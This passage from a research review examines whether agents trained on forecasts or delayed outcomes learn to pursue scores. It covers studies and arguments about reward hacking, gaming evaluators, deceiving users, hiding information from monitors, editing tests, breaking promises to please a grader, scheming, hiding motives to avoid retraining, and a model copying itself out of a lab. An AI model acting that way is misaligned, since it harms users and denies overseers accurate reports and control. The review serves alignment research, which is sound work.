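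- Some users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the simulation, users who went ahead had a good experience and gave better ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead.
- In conversations about personal problems, some users gave better ratings when the model encouraged violence, theft or drug use. The model learned to encourage them.
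- Asked about politics, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied, including extreme ones.

In the personal-problem conversations, the harmful behaviour appeared even when only 2% of users rewarded it. The model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and treated the rest properly. Checking a random sample of conversations could easily miss this, and standard tests for toxicity and flattery mostly failed to detect it.

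The remedies were unreliable. Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up to 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better overall, but in the booking task it led the trained model to switch from lying about bookings to trying to talk users out of travelling.

These conversations lasted only one or two turns. Exploratory runs of up to ten turns produced no significant increase in harmful behaviour, which Williams and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The study is therefore good evidence that models can learn to game their evaluators, but not that longer horizons make this worse. Similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters suggest that the problem isn't specific to Llama. All the users were simulated, and some of their reactions were unrealistic by design.

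### Rewarding each step by its foreseeable usefulness

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to train agents for long tasks without rewarding them for setting up later rewards. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An overseer, which can be a person or a model, judges how useful each action will be for the rest of the task. Training then gives that action credit only for its own reward:

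$$\text{ordinary RL: } r_t + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k>t}\gamma^{k-t}r_k\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_t + r^A_t$$

Here $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A_t$ is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the action improves later prospects. The optimization uses a discount factor of zero, so the agent is trained to account for later effects only through the overseer's approval.

Suppose the shop agent rewrites the stock-counting rules on day 5 so that damaged goods count as sellable on day 30. If the only reward is the day-30 forecast, ordinary training reinforces the rule change for raising that forecast. MONA sets the reward for the rule change on day 5, based on whether the overseer thinks it will help the shop. A predicted-outcome reward is therefore not enough to make training an instance of MONA, because ordinary training on that reward still reinforces early actions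 for their later effects on the predictor's inputs.

In the influence diagram, an action under MONA can affect the reward only through its immediate result, the immediate reward and the approval, not through later states or rewards. MONA also removes the resolution lag, since an overseer can judge an order on the day the agent places it.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the same rewards for both methods. The difference was whether an early step received credit for later ones.

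In the coding experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program. A grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. The reward for the program was mainly the share of these tests it passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it used the same already sorted list in all ten tests and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged.

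In the loan test, the model summarized a loan application and then made the loan decision from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible average without nationality was $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. With ordinary training, the model's average reward exceeded this because the model learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones with the same finances, which the monitor didn't detect.

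The third test used a small grid on which an agent pushes a box into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera first, then push in a second box and collect another reward. The table's figures for this test come from released training data that Heath (2026) examined in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*.

| Test | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
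|---|---|---|
| Coding | High score on its own tests, poor score on independent ones | Lower score on its own tests, better score on independent ones |
| Loans | Above 0.4, using hidden nationality | About 0.4, without nationality |
| Camera | Blocked the camera in 91.5% of attempts, behaved as intended in 7.7% | Blocked it in none, behaved as intended in 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also started one MONA run on the grid with an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent learned to stop. So MONA changed what training rewarded, and didn't just keep the agent from discovering the trick. The designers built all three tests around a known trick, so the results don't show how often such tricks arise in ordinary work.

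### What MONA gives up

MONA can do better than copying the overseer. If the approval equals an expert's true expected return after each action, the resulting policy is at least as good as the expert. If the approval equals the best possible expected return, the policy is optimal. In practice, the agent misses any good plan whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to leading Go players but turned out to be brilliant.

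The three tests provide little evidence of how large this loss is, because most of the long plans available in them were undesirable. A developer can reduce the loss by optimizing over several steps instead of one. On the grid, longer horizons helped the agent succeed when the approval was noisy, but also made it more likely to block the camera. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of that time and recommended better monitoring first.

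In the shop example, MONA can get even an ordinary decision wrong. An overseer who doesn't suspect a problem with the cheap kettles will approve the order on day 12, and MONA doesn't use the year's profit to correct the mistake. It removes the reward for misleading the developer later on, but the agent learns only as much about kettles as the overseer knows.

### Can the agent game the overseer?

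This training can still reward influencing the overseer, because the reward depends on the overseer's approval. An agent could argue for the cheap kettles so persuasively that the overseer approves them. The shopping chatbot that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings similarly misled its evaluators.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA doesn't prevent tricks that need only one step. They reply that a single step is usually easier to check than a plan of many steps, so developers should make steps small enough to judge and help overseers judge them. They concede that for systems far more capable than people, the safe step might have to be very small. In the shop, even one kettle order is hard to judge, so their reply is weaker for work whose consequences arrive late.

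Showing the overseer what happened next worked for Liang and colleagues, but it can bring back the problem that MONA is meant to solve. In one version of the loan test, a frozen copy of the model used each summary to make the decision, and the summary's approval came from scoring the result. The agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen copy acted on it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want approval to depend on whether a plan looks good in advance. Someone training a shop agent would have to choose between an overseer who can be misled about the kettles and one whose approval rewards whatever produces good-looking results.

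An agent might still find the first step of a longer trick by accident, if that step earns approval. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such tricks. The risk also depends on the algorithm. The Q-learning agents that failed the prisoner's-dilemma test did so even with a discount factor of zero. MONA's language-model experiments used policy gradients on separate single steps, which avoids that particular failure.

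A practical system would also need an overseer that learns from examples. Heath tried this on the camera grid with two classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting camera-blocking, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. The best run never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of attempts. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings were run only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything also has little chance to block the camera, so this result is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe.

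## Would such a model care about the long-run outcome or about the score?

MONA limits the plans that training can reward, but an agent's later behaviour also depends on what it learned to aim for. Suppose the household goods shop's agent trains on a day-30 forecast of the year's profit and becomes very good at raising that forecast. The owner then lets the agent run a real shop for a year. The agent may have learned to pursue profit or to pursue high forecasts, and its behaviour throughout training may have been the same either way.

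### Four things the agent could pursue

Take the simple predictor from the discount example, which forecasts the year's profit from first-month sales alone. An agent trained on its forecasts could learn to pursue:

- the real outcome, which is the shop's profit over the year
- the predictor's output, however the predictor calculates it (this is score-seeking)
- the early signs that the predictor relies on, here first-month sales
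- no single goal, only a set of habits such as restocking before weekends

The table shows what each agent would do in three situations. In the last one, the developer has switched to a forecast based on gross profit, which discounts reduce. The agent knows about the switch but has not trained since.

| What the agent pursues | Can stock a popular, reliable kettle | Can offer a 20% discount | Can offer the discount after the switch |
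|---|---|---|---|
| The year's profit | Stocks it | Refuses | Refuses |
| The predictor's output | Stocks it | Offers it | Refuses |
| First-month sales | Stocks it | Offers it | Offers it |
| Habits | Stocks it if that is its habit | Does whatever it did in training | Does the same as before |

The reliable kettle raises sales, the forecast and the year's profit, so all four agents can earn the same reward for stocking it. The advantage in the policy-gradient rule depends on what the agent did and what reward followed, not on why. So where the predictor and the outcome favour the same actions, the reward can't favour one aim over another. The weight changes can still differ, because the gradient depends on how the model arrived at its action.

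*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes a similar point about three broader groups of models, which could all behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. Fitness-seekers pursue reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. Schemers pursue it as a means to long-term power. Kludges are collections of learned aims that happened to work in training. In a new situation, a competent reward-seeker would look for new ways to score, while a kludge would probably not pursue a strategy unlike anything in its training.

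### What a 2% disagreement does

Now suppose the forecast and the real outcome favour different actions in 2% of rollouts. In those rollouts, score-seeking earns 0.3 more reward than pursuing profit, and in the rest the two earn the same. The average difference is

$$0.98 \times 0 + 0.02 \times 0.3 = 0.006$$

Training therefore favours score-seeking by 0.006 per rollout. A developer would find this hard to notice, because if rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 20,000 rollouts of each kind.

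A small advantage for score-seeking can still matter because it accumulates over updates. In a simple model, the agent sometimes pursues profit and sometimes the score, and each update raises the log-odds of score-seeking by its average advantage. With the small advantage, score-seeking takes about 770 updates to go from 1% to 50%, or about 2,300 if it starts at one in a million. With an advantage of 0.3, going from 1% to 50% would take about 15. Whether score-seeking becomes common therefore depends on how long training lasts and how common it was at the start.

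Thinking about the predictor may also lower a score-seeking model's reward. If it lowers the reward by 0.01 in every rollout, training favours pursuing profit by 0.004. Carlsmith makes a similar point about employees whose supervisor judges long-term prospects well and is hard to manipulate. An employee who simply pursues profit may get better reviews than one who spends time thinking about the supervisor. A better predictor also reduces the advantage of score-seeking. If the predictor disagreed with the outcome in only 0.2% of rollouts, any loss of reward above 0.0006 per rollout would cancel that advantage.

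The calculation doesn't show that the agent becomes a score-seeker in general. An agent that pursues profit in 98% of rollouts and habitually offers discounts in the other 2% earns the same reward as a general score-seeker. Training might therefore teach only the discount habit, since extending it to other rollouts wouldn't increase the reward.

### Which methods lengthen the incentivized episode?

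If the reward were the year's actual profit, discounts would no longer increase it. A method can correct the agent this way only if it lengthens the incentivized episode, the span of time whose outcomes training directly pressures the model to optimize.

| Method | Consequences that can affect the update | Does it lengthen the incentivized episode? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | Those already in the recorded rewards, with more weight on later ones | Not beyond the last recorded reward |
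| Longer rollout | Those up to the end of the rollout | Yes |
| Reward backfilling | Those up to the date of the outcome | Yes, if training is still running then |
| Replay of past events | None after the rollout ends | No |
| Simulation | Simulated ones | Yes, in simulated time |
| Hindsight credit assignment | The same ones as before, divided differently among actions | No |
| Bootstrapping from a critic | Those up to the cut-off | No |
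| Predicted-outcome reward | Those up to the forecast | No |
| Milestone rewards | Those up to the last milestone | No |
| MONA | The step's immediate result and the overseer's approval | No, it shortens it to about one step |

Training in simulation pushes the agent to plan for a whole simulated year, which may take only a few hours to run. It's therefore unclear whether the agent will plan a year or a few hours ahead in a real shop.

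A critic is harder to classify if the developer later refits it on real outcomes. Suppose the rollout with the cheap kettles ends on day 30, and the critic values the shop at $61,000. A year later the real profit is $38,000, and the developer adds this to the critic's training data. Carlsmith's test requires both that the outcome cause an update and that the update directly punish the model for ignoring that outcome when it chose the action.

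If the developer uses the refitted critic only on new rollouts, the old shop's loss still affects later updates by making the agent less likely to buy such kettles. But the updates would be the same if the record had come from a shop run by someone else, which is a reason not to count them as punishment for the first order. They respond to the predicted consequences of the new orders, and the old order receives no further credit or blame. On this reading, the incentivized episode is still thirty days.

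The answer changes if the developer recalculates the stored rollout's advantages with the refitted critic. The kettle order's own consequences then affect the update to that order, so the incentivized episode extends to the date of the outcome. The added pressure may be weak, since one result among thousands may barely change the critic's estimate. If that result corrects a tenth of the error, the estimate falls from $61,000 to $58,700, and only $2,300 of the $23,000 shortfall affects the update. A critic that fitted this one outcome exactly would have the same effect as reward backfilling.

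The same distinction applies when a developer follows a quarter of the shops for the full year. Using their profits as rewards lengthens the incentivized episode for those shops, but using the profits only to fit the critic for new rollouts doesn't.

### Long episodes and long-term goals

The length of the incentivized episode doesn't determine how far ahead a model's goals reach. Beyond-episode goals, which concern what happens after the episode ends, matter for safety because scheming requires them. Carlsmith defines scheming as performing well in training in order to gain power later. He put its probability at about 25% for a goal-directed model of somewhat more than human ability that understands its own training, assuming standard training methods and varied, long-horizon tasks. He suggested that shorter tasks might lower the risk.

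In the first case, developers train on long episodes, such as a calendar month. Training then punishes the model for ignoring consequences within the month. It doesn't directly push the model to care about anything later, and it penalizes a model that gives up reward within the month for a more distant benefit. The exception is a model that already understands its training and earns high reward to protect its goal. Carlsmith notes that this argument works equally well for five minutes and for a month. But a longer episode makes an ordinary reward-seeker more dangerous, because the model could benefit from any attempt to seize control of the reward process that succeeds within the month.

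Carlsmith still thinks longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. Besides a distant goal, a scheming model may need the habit of considering distant consequences and the ability to predict them, and month-long tasks train both. This argument assumes that a model's goals are not separate from its skills. If a model has a general planning ability that can serve any goal, episode length should matter less. He also has a hazy intuition that a model trained to look a year ahead would more easily come to care about the indefinite future than one trained to look five minutes ahead. He admits he can't justify this, since five minutes is not clearly a simpler limit than a month.

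In the second case, a developer uses short episodes to teach a long-term goal, for example by rewarding predicted outcomes. If this succeeded, the developer would have caused goal misgeneralization on purpose. Goal misgeneralization normally means that a model learns a goal that earned high reward in training but differs from the one the reward specified. Here the year's profit doesn't affect the reward, so the specified goal lies within the episode, but the developer hopes the model will care about the year's profit anyway. A model that learned exactly the specified goal would pursue good assessments, which the developer wanted to avoid.

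Training a model to care about the long-run outcome carries risks even if it succeeds. The model would have a goal that extends beyond the episode, and how far ahead it learns to look would depend on what the assessors consider rather than on the episode's length. If they assess how a shop will be doing in ten years, a thirty-day rollout can train the agent to think ten years ahead.

Assessments may also fail to show which long-term goal the model has learned. Carlsmith imagines a model whose work looks likely to make a company successful in three years, while the assessors can't tell whether it will also do serious harm to others. A reward given after three years could take the harm into account. In the shop, one agent's goal might be profit from satisfied customers, and another's might be profit by any means. During the first month both could place sensible orders and get the same forecast,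 even if the second would later refuse to replace broken kettles. A developer who was counting on the agent to value honesty might never find out that it didn't.

Carlsmith calls such assessments noisier than real outcomes, but a forecast also leaves out later evidence about the agent's goal, which averaging over more rollouts can't supply. The less certain step in his argument is that training on short episodes would produce a long-term goal at all. He leaves this open because the model might learn to optimize the assessments instead.

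### Does a short training horizon produce short-term goals?

Rohin Shah, who leads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, said in a June 2026 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, that developers might easily train models to be deceptive by accident. But he expected them to run reinforcement learning over "a week or a month at most", not a year. The episode's summary gives only a week. He was not speaking for Google DeepMind.

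Shah predicts that, by default, a model trained this way will exploit flaws in its reward to get a high score by the end of that period. He thinks a goal that motivates taking over the world would need a much longer horizon. Short-term deception might generalize into such a goal. He considers this plausible enough to work on, but he doesn't think existing arguments show that it is likely.

His argument needs two premises. The first is that training horizons stay short. The calculation for two-week rollouts supports the view that rollouts will stay short, but backfilling or simulation can still make the incentivized episode long.

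The second premise is that a model's goals usually extend about as far into the future as its training does. This premise is the weaker of the two here, because developers who reward forecasts are trying to make the goals extend further. If Shah is right, they will usually fail and get an agent that pursues the day-30 forecast. That would be bad for the shop's owner but less dangerous than an agent with ambitious goals of its own.

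### Does reward become the goal?

Alex Turner (TurnTrout) disputes that models come to pursue reward by default. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he describes reward as strengthening whatever processing led to it. Suppose a person rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is probably processing information about rubbish and bins as it does so, so training strengthens its tendency to tidy up. If the robot later learns that a button delivers the reward, it has no established tendency to pursue the button for its own sake. It may even avoid pressing the button, because the resulting update could make it care less about tidying.

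One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if an agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its environment, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for passing on genes but didn't produce animals that care mainly about doing so.

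This reply works for the 98% of rollouts in which forecast and profit agree. In the other 2%, selecting for a high forecast selects for high first-month sales, the predictor's only input, rather than for profit. So even if Turner is right that the agent won't pursue the forecast itself, the owner could still get an agent that offers harmful discounts because it learned to pursue sales.

Turner has since changed part of his argument, and in a follow-up on his TurnTrout site he considers reward-seeking more likely. In 2022 he expected models to think about reward only rarely early in training, which would give training little chance to strengthen those thoughts. One reason for the change is that language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. Another is that they may have absorbed the stereotype that clever AIs chase reward. He also thinks it would be easy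 to deliberately make a model prioritize reward.

He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, meaning a model that reliably prefers reward without a completed task to a completed task without reward. He distinguishes this from specification gaming, where a model finds an unintended way to score well on the task, as language models often do. Discounts that raise the forecast are specification gaming whatever the agent's motive. They would be evidence of reward optimization only if the agent offered them for the sake of the forecast.

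The argument is also limited to certain algorithms. Turner wrote about policy-gradient methods such as PPO, and suspects that for other systems the answer depends on how much of their computation goes into searching for good plans as they act. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. For language models, the argument's most doubtful premise was that reward-related thinking is absent at the start, and Turner has dropped it.

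### What agents with a learned value function come to want

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that an agent that plans with a learned world model and a learned value function tries to achieve things, but generally not to maximize its reward signal. It chooses plans that its value function rates highly, and that function assigns value to concepts in its world model, such as food or friendship for a person. When a reward is higher than predicted, learning raises the value of whatever the agent was considering at the time. That could be the reward signal itself, but it could also be any of many other concepts.

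Byrnes expects the concept that predicts a reward first to keep most of the credit, which he calls "finders keepers". A child learns that sweets are enjoyable and only later learns about the brain signals involved. By then the child already predicts the enjoyment correctly, so no prediction error is left to make the brain signals desirable. A shop agent might similarly learn to value repeat customers before it learns how the predictor works.

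But this protection lasts only while the first concept keeps predicting the reward. If the agent expects reward to follow repeat customers, a discount that earns 0.3 more than predicted creates a new prediction error. The agent could then attach value to sales or to the forecast, since both explain the extra reward. Finders keepers is therefore weakest in the 2% of cases where score and outcome differ.

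Byrnes also suggests that credit may go mainly to signals that come shortly before the prediction error. When the reward is a day-30 forecast, the month's final sales and cash figures come just before it. If he is right about timing, the agent would be more likely to value those figures than the forecast or a profit still months away.

This argument applies less directly to today's language-model agents. Their critic usually helps calculate updates and does not choose actions, so what the critic learns to value need not become the policy's goal. In the comments on *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes language models, whose tendencies come mostly from pretraining, from the systems his argument is about, whose tendencies come almost entirely from reinforcement learning. He also assumes that those systems keep learning in use, so that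 unfamiliar situations soon become familiar, but for the shop, learning from the real outcome of an unfamiliar order would take a year.

Byrnes also isn't reassured by the possibility that an agent may not want reward itself. In the same comments, he says it makes little difference whether an agent is ruthless because it is thinking about reward or because ruthlessness seems right to it. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he says an AI might plausibly copy itself out of a laboratory in secret and amass power if it could get away with it.

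### Which motives does training select for?

Recent work divides reward-seeking into narrower motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, whether or not they appear in the same record. A model might pursue the reward for the whole episode, or only the return credited to its current action. With one final reward and no discounting, the two quantities are equal, so training doesn't favor either motive over the other. MONA separates them by giving each action its own approval. Redwood suggests that a model that cares only about each action's return might be safer, because taking over with one action would be nearly impossible.

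The same post discusses how long a reward-seeking model would think its episode lasts once deployed. The shop agent, for example, was trained on thirty-day rollouts but will now work for a year. It might aim for a high forecast every thirty days or treat the whole year as one episode. Redwood considers it uncertain how such a model would behave in deployment. A model that believes its episode is long has more time for a dangerous plan to succeed.

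*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) considers models that want reward beyond the current episode, for instance for every copy with the same weights. A shop agent with this motive would have a reason to distort the records used to refit the predictor, even though the refit would come too late to raise its own reward. If the distortion did not lower its own reward, training would not discourage it. If copies worked on a shared project but were rewarded separately, helping another copy would lower the agent's own reward, and training would discourage the wider motive.

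The post gives a 55% probability that reward-seeking models in the near future will care only about the current episode. It gives 25% to models that care about later episodes and hide this to avoid retraining, and 20% to models that care about later episodes without hiding it. These probabilities are tentative judgements, and they assume that the model seeks reward.

*Physics of RL* gives a reason why score-seeking might emerge even if it starts out rare. In its mathematical toy model, more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely, and enough variety can make up for a low starting probability. A habit like restocking towels before a weekend helps only in a shop, while working out what the grader rewards could help with any task. But trying to achieve each task's real purpose is just as general. Variety could therefore favour both motives over narrow habits. Which one the model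 learned would still depend on its inclinations before training and on how often the highest-scoring action differed from the one that best served the task's purpose.

Anthropic puts more weight on those earlier inclinations. Its persona selection model describes a language model as an author that can simulate many characters, including the assistant that users meet. On this view, rewarding harmful discounts might make the assistant more like a manager who games targets, and that change could affect its behavior in other tasks.

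Selection during training may not fully determine an AI's motives either. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that its model leaves out reflection, which might turn out to be the main source of those motives. It also predicts that motives will change during use as AIs gain better memory and communicate more with one another. An agent that runs a shop for a year and keeps its own notes would have time for its motives to change, and the forecast used to train it would predate those changes.

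## What do experiments show about what trained models pursue?

A direct test would train matched language models, one on a late outcome, one on a critic and one on a forecast, then give each a choice where the score and the outcome favour different actions. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The existing evidence is indirect and comes mostly from simple game-playing agents and language models whose rewards arrived immediately.

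### The closest comparison

The closest experiment is the shopping-advice study by Liang and colleagues. Training on hindsight ratings, which evaluators gave after seeing a simulated result, served shoppers better than training on immediate ratings, which depend on the evaluator's forecast of that result.

Some of the difference carried over to unrelated tasks. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B only on shopping conversations, then tested it on TrustLLM, a trustworthiness benchmark.

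| Test | Before training | Immediate ratings | Hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding false claims (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Flattery (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| Refusing requests for private information (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Hindsight training therefore taught the model more than facts about televisions, although flattery changed only slightly. But a model would have the same reason to be honest whether it pursued good hindsight ratings or benefits for shoppers. Liang and colleagues never gave either chatbot a choice in which these goals conflicted, so the study compares the chatbots' behaviour but not their goals.

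### Agents that pursued the wrong thing at no cost in training

An agent can earn full reward in training while pursuing something other than what is rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, and it learned to reach the coin reliably. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

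Counting collected coins can hide this failure, because an agent that ignores coins still runs into many of them. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small gap could come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent passed the coin, then jumped up and down at the far end without turning back.

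Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in other games:

| Training | Changed test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Find cheese, always in the maze's top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Find a yellow diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Usually went to the gem (89% of 102 trials) |
| Open chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

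The last game is the most relevant to late outcomes. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, but it learned to pursue keys. It needed a key for every chest, and it found keys more often than it received reward. Similarly, an agent for the household goods shop could train on the year's actual profit and learn to pursue full shelves. Waiting for the outcome makes the reward correct, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn to pursue that outcome.

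In CoinRun, the policy and its critic learned different substitutes for the coin, so a developer can't infer a policy's goal from its critic's values. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and the highest value to the spot just before the end wall. When the researchers made that wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents run past it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in new levels. In the cheese maze, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on the corner.

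Varying the levels worked in CoinRun because running right got no reward in the unusual levels, so training pushed the agent towards the coin. If an agent running a shop is rewarded on a forecast, the 2% of rollouts where forecast and profit differ would instead teach it that the forecast, or the sales behind it, matters more than profit.

### Habit or goal?

An agent that runs right could be following a habit rather than pursuing a goal. One way to tell is to check whether its choices in new situations are consistent with each other. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, and then trained most of them on a second object. Next, they tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, some with colours and shapes that no agent had seen.

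For each agent, they gave every object a score $s$ and assumed that the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Nothing in training required this consistency, and a collection of unrelated habits would be unlikely to produce it. But an automatic attraction to certain shapes could, so the result doesn't show that the agents planned to reach them.

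Agents also went on valuing features of the first object after training on the second. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent learned less about the second object's new features, and reversing the order of training could change its final preferences. A developer who trains a shop agent on monthly sales and then switches to yearly profit might therefore get an agent that still values sales. The agents in these experiments were small image-processing networks, though, and language models start reinforcement learning with far more knowledge.

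### Do language models learn to follow the grader?

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes text versions of classic safety puzzles, each with an observed reward for training and a hidden reward that measures safety. Training on the observed reward widened the gap between the two in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and finer credit assignment did not fix this. The models settled on strategies that already earned reward before they found safer ones, so their low hidden reward may reflect too little exploration rather than a preference for the observed reward. Some behaviour that looked safe came from the models misunderstanding the task.

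More direct evidence comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believed about its grader and measured whether its behaviour followed:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, about a world in which the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer another. A second set reversed the two preferences.
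2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set. The documents described preferences but never showed a model acting on them.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used a given style.

If $p_1$ is the rate of a style when the grader favours it and $p_2$ is the rate when the other party does, the measure is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

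A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The researchers put the information in documents because models can recognize a test when the prompt describes the conflict. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and chose the users' style.

The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run that trained capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's preference for the grader grew during the run. Its preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little, so the later model wasn't just more responsive to everyone.

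Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were higher in the first condition than in the second, by a factor of about 2 for the early version and nearly 70 for the late version. The late version broke its promise about as often in the first condition as it had before seeing any documents, so most of the difference between conditions came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

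Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the test files when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. This training raised one model's average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points, and the other's from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, and a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't explain why a model changes how it writes loops when it learns which style the grader prefers.

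This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce score-seeking, but it comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and none of the tests involved a delayed outcome. The models may also recall the documents unevenly. In one published example, the model remembered the grader's preference but not the leadership's. The researchers checked several other explanations for the trend, including better recall in later versions, and found that none accounted for it.

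### Does reward hacking spread to other misbehaviour?

If a model learns to seek a high score in general, training it to cheat on one task could change its behaviour on others. Højmark and colleagues cite two earlier studies of this. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether models that learn flattery go on to tamper with their own reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues (late 2025) found that training on open reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. Changing the training instructions to conflict less with the rewarded behaviour can partly prevent this.

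Training on reward hacking doesn't always lead to broader misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on transcripts of reward hacking, gave no misaligned answers on the main test of misalignment. However, an internal feature linked to a "toxic persona" became more active, which the paper treats as a possible early warning. Fine-tuning on transcripts also differs from reinforcement learning, in which the model finds the cheats itself and earns reward for them.

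### What cheating on evaluations reveals

Models can cheat often enough to make their abilities hard to measure. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

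| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust, and notes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that OpenAI agents involved in a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had spent days trying to make an evaluation's scorer accept cheating. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind such incidents and how training produced them.

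Models may cheat for several reasons, so their motives remain uncertain. A model might aim to finish the task but give too little weight to a rule about how to finish it, which would be weak instruction-following. Stating the rule more clearly may then reduce cheating, but it would also stop a model that aims for a high score and expects a penalty for breaking the rule, so a drop in cheating wouldn't show which motive the model had. A model may also be repeating a trick that worked in training, without considering the scorer.

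A bad outcome is even weaker evidence about an agent's goals, because the agent may be pursuing a good outcome and be bad at achieving it. In the wholesale simulation, models often noted a problem, such as a product running out, without changing their later orders.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A test based on the shop could distinguish these possibilities. It needs a simulator that can simulate in minutes the year after the agent's last order, and can return to any saved morning, as the one built by Bansal and colleagues does. The late outcome would be simulated, but that is enough to study what a model learns from a reward that depends on it.

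1. The developer fits a forecast of yearly profit to first-month sales in simulated shops, then freezes it.
2. Three copies of one open model train on the same thirty-day tasks. The first copy's reward is the year's profit. The second copy's is the day-30 value from a critic, which the developer keeps refitting on shops followed for the full year. The third copy's is the frozen forecast. Training leaves out any option that raises the forecast but lowers profit.
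3. The developer checks that all three copies run the shop about equally well. Otherwise, later differences could reflect skill.
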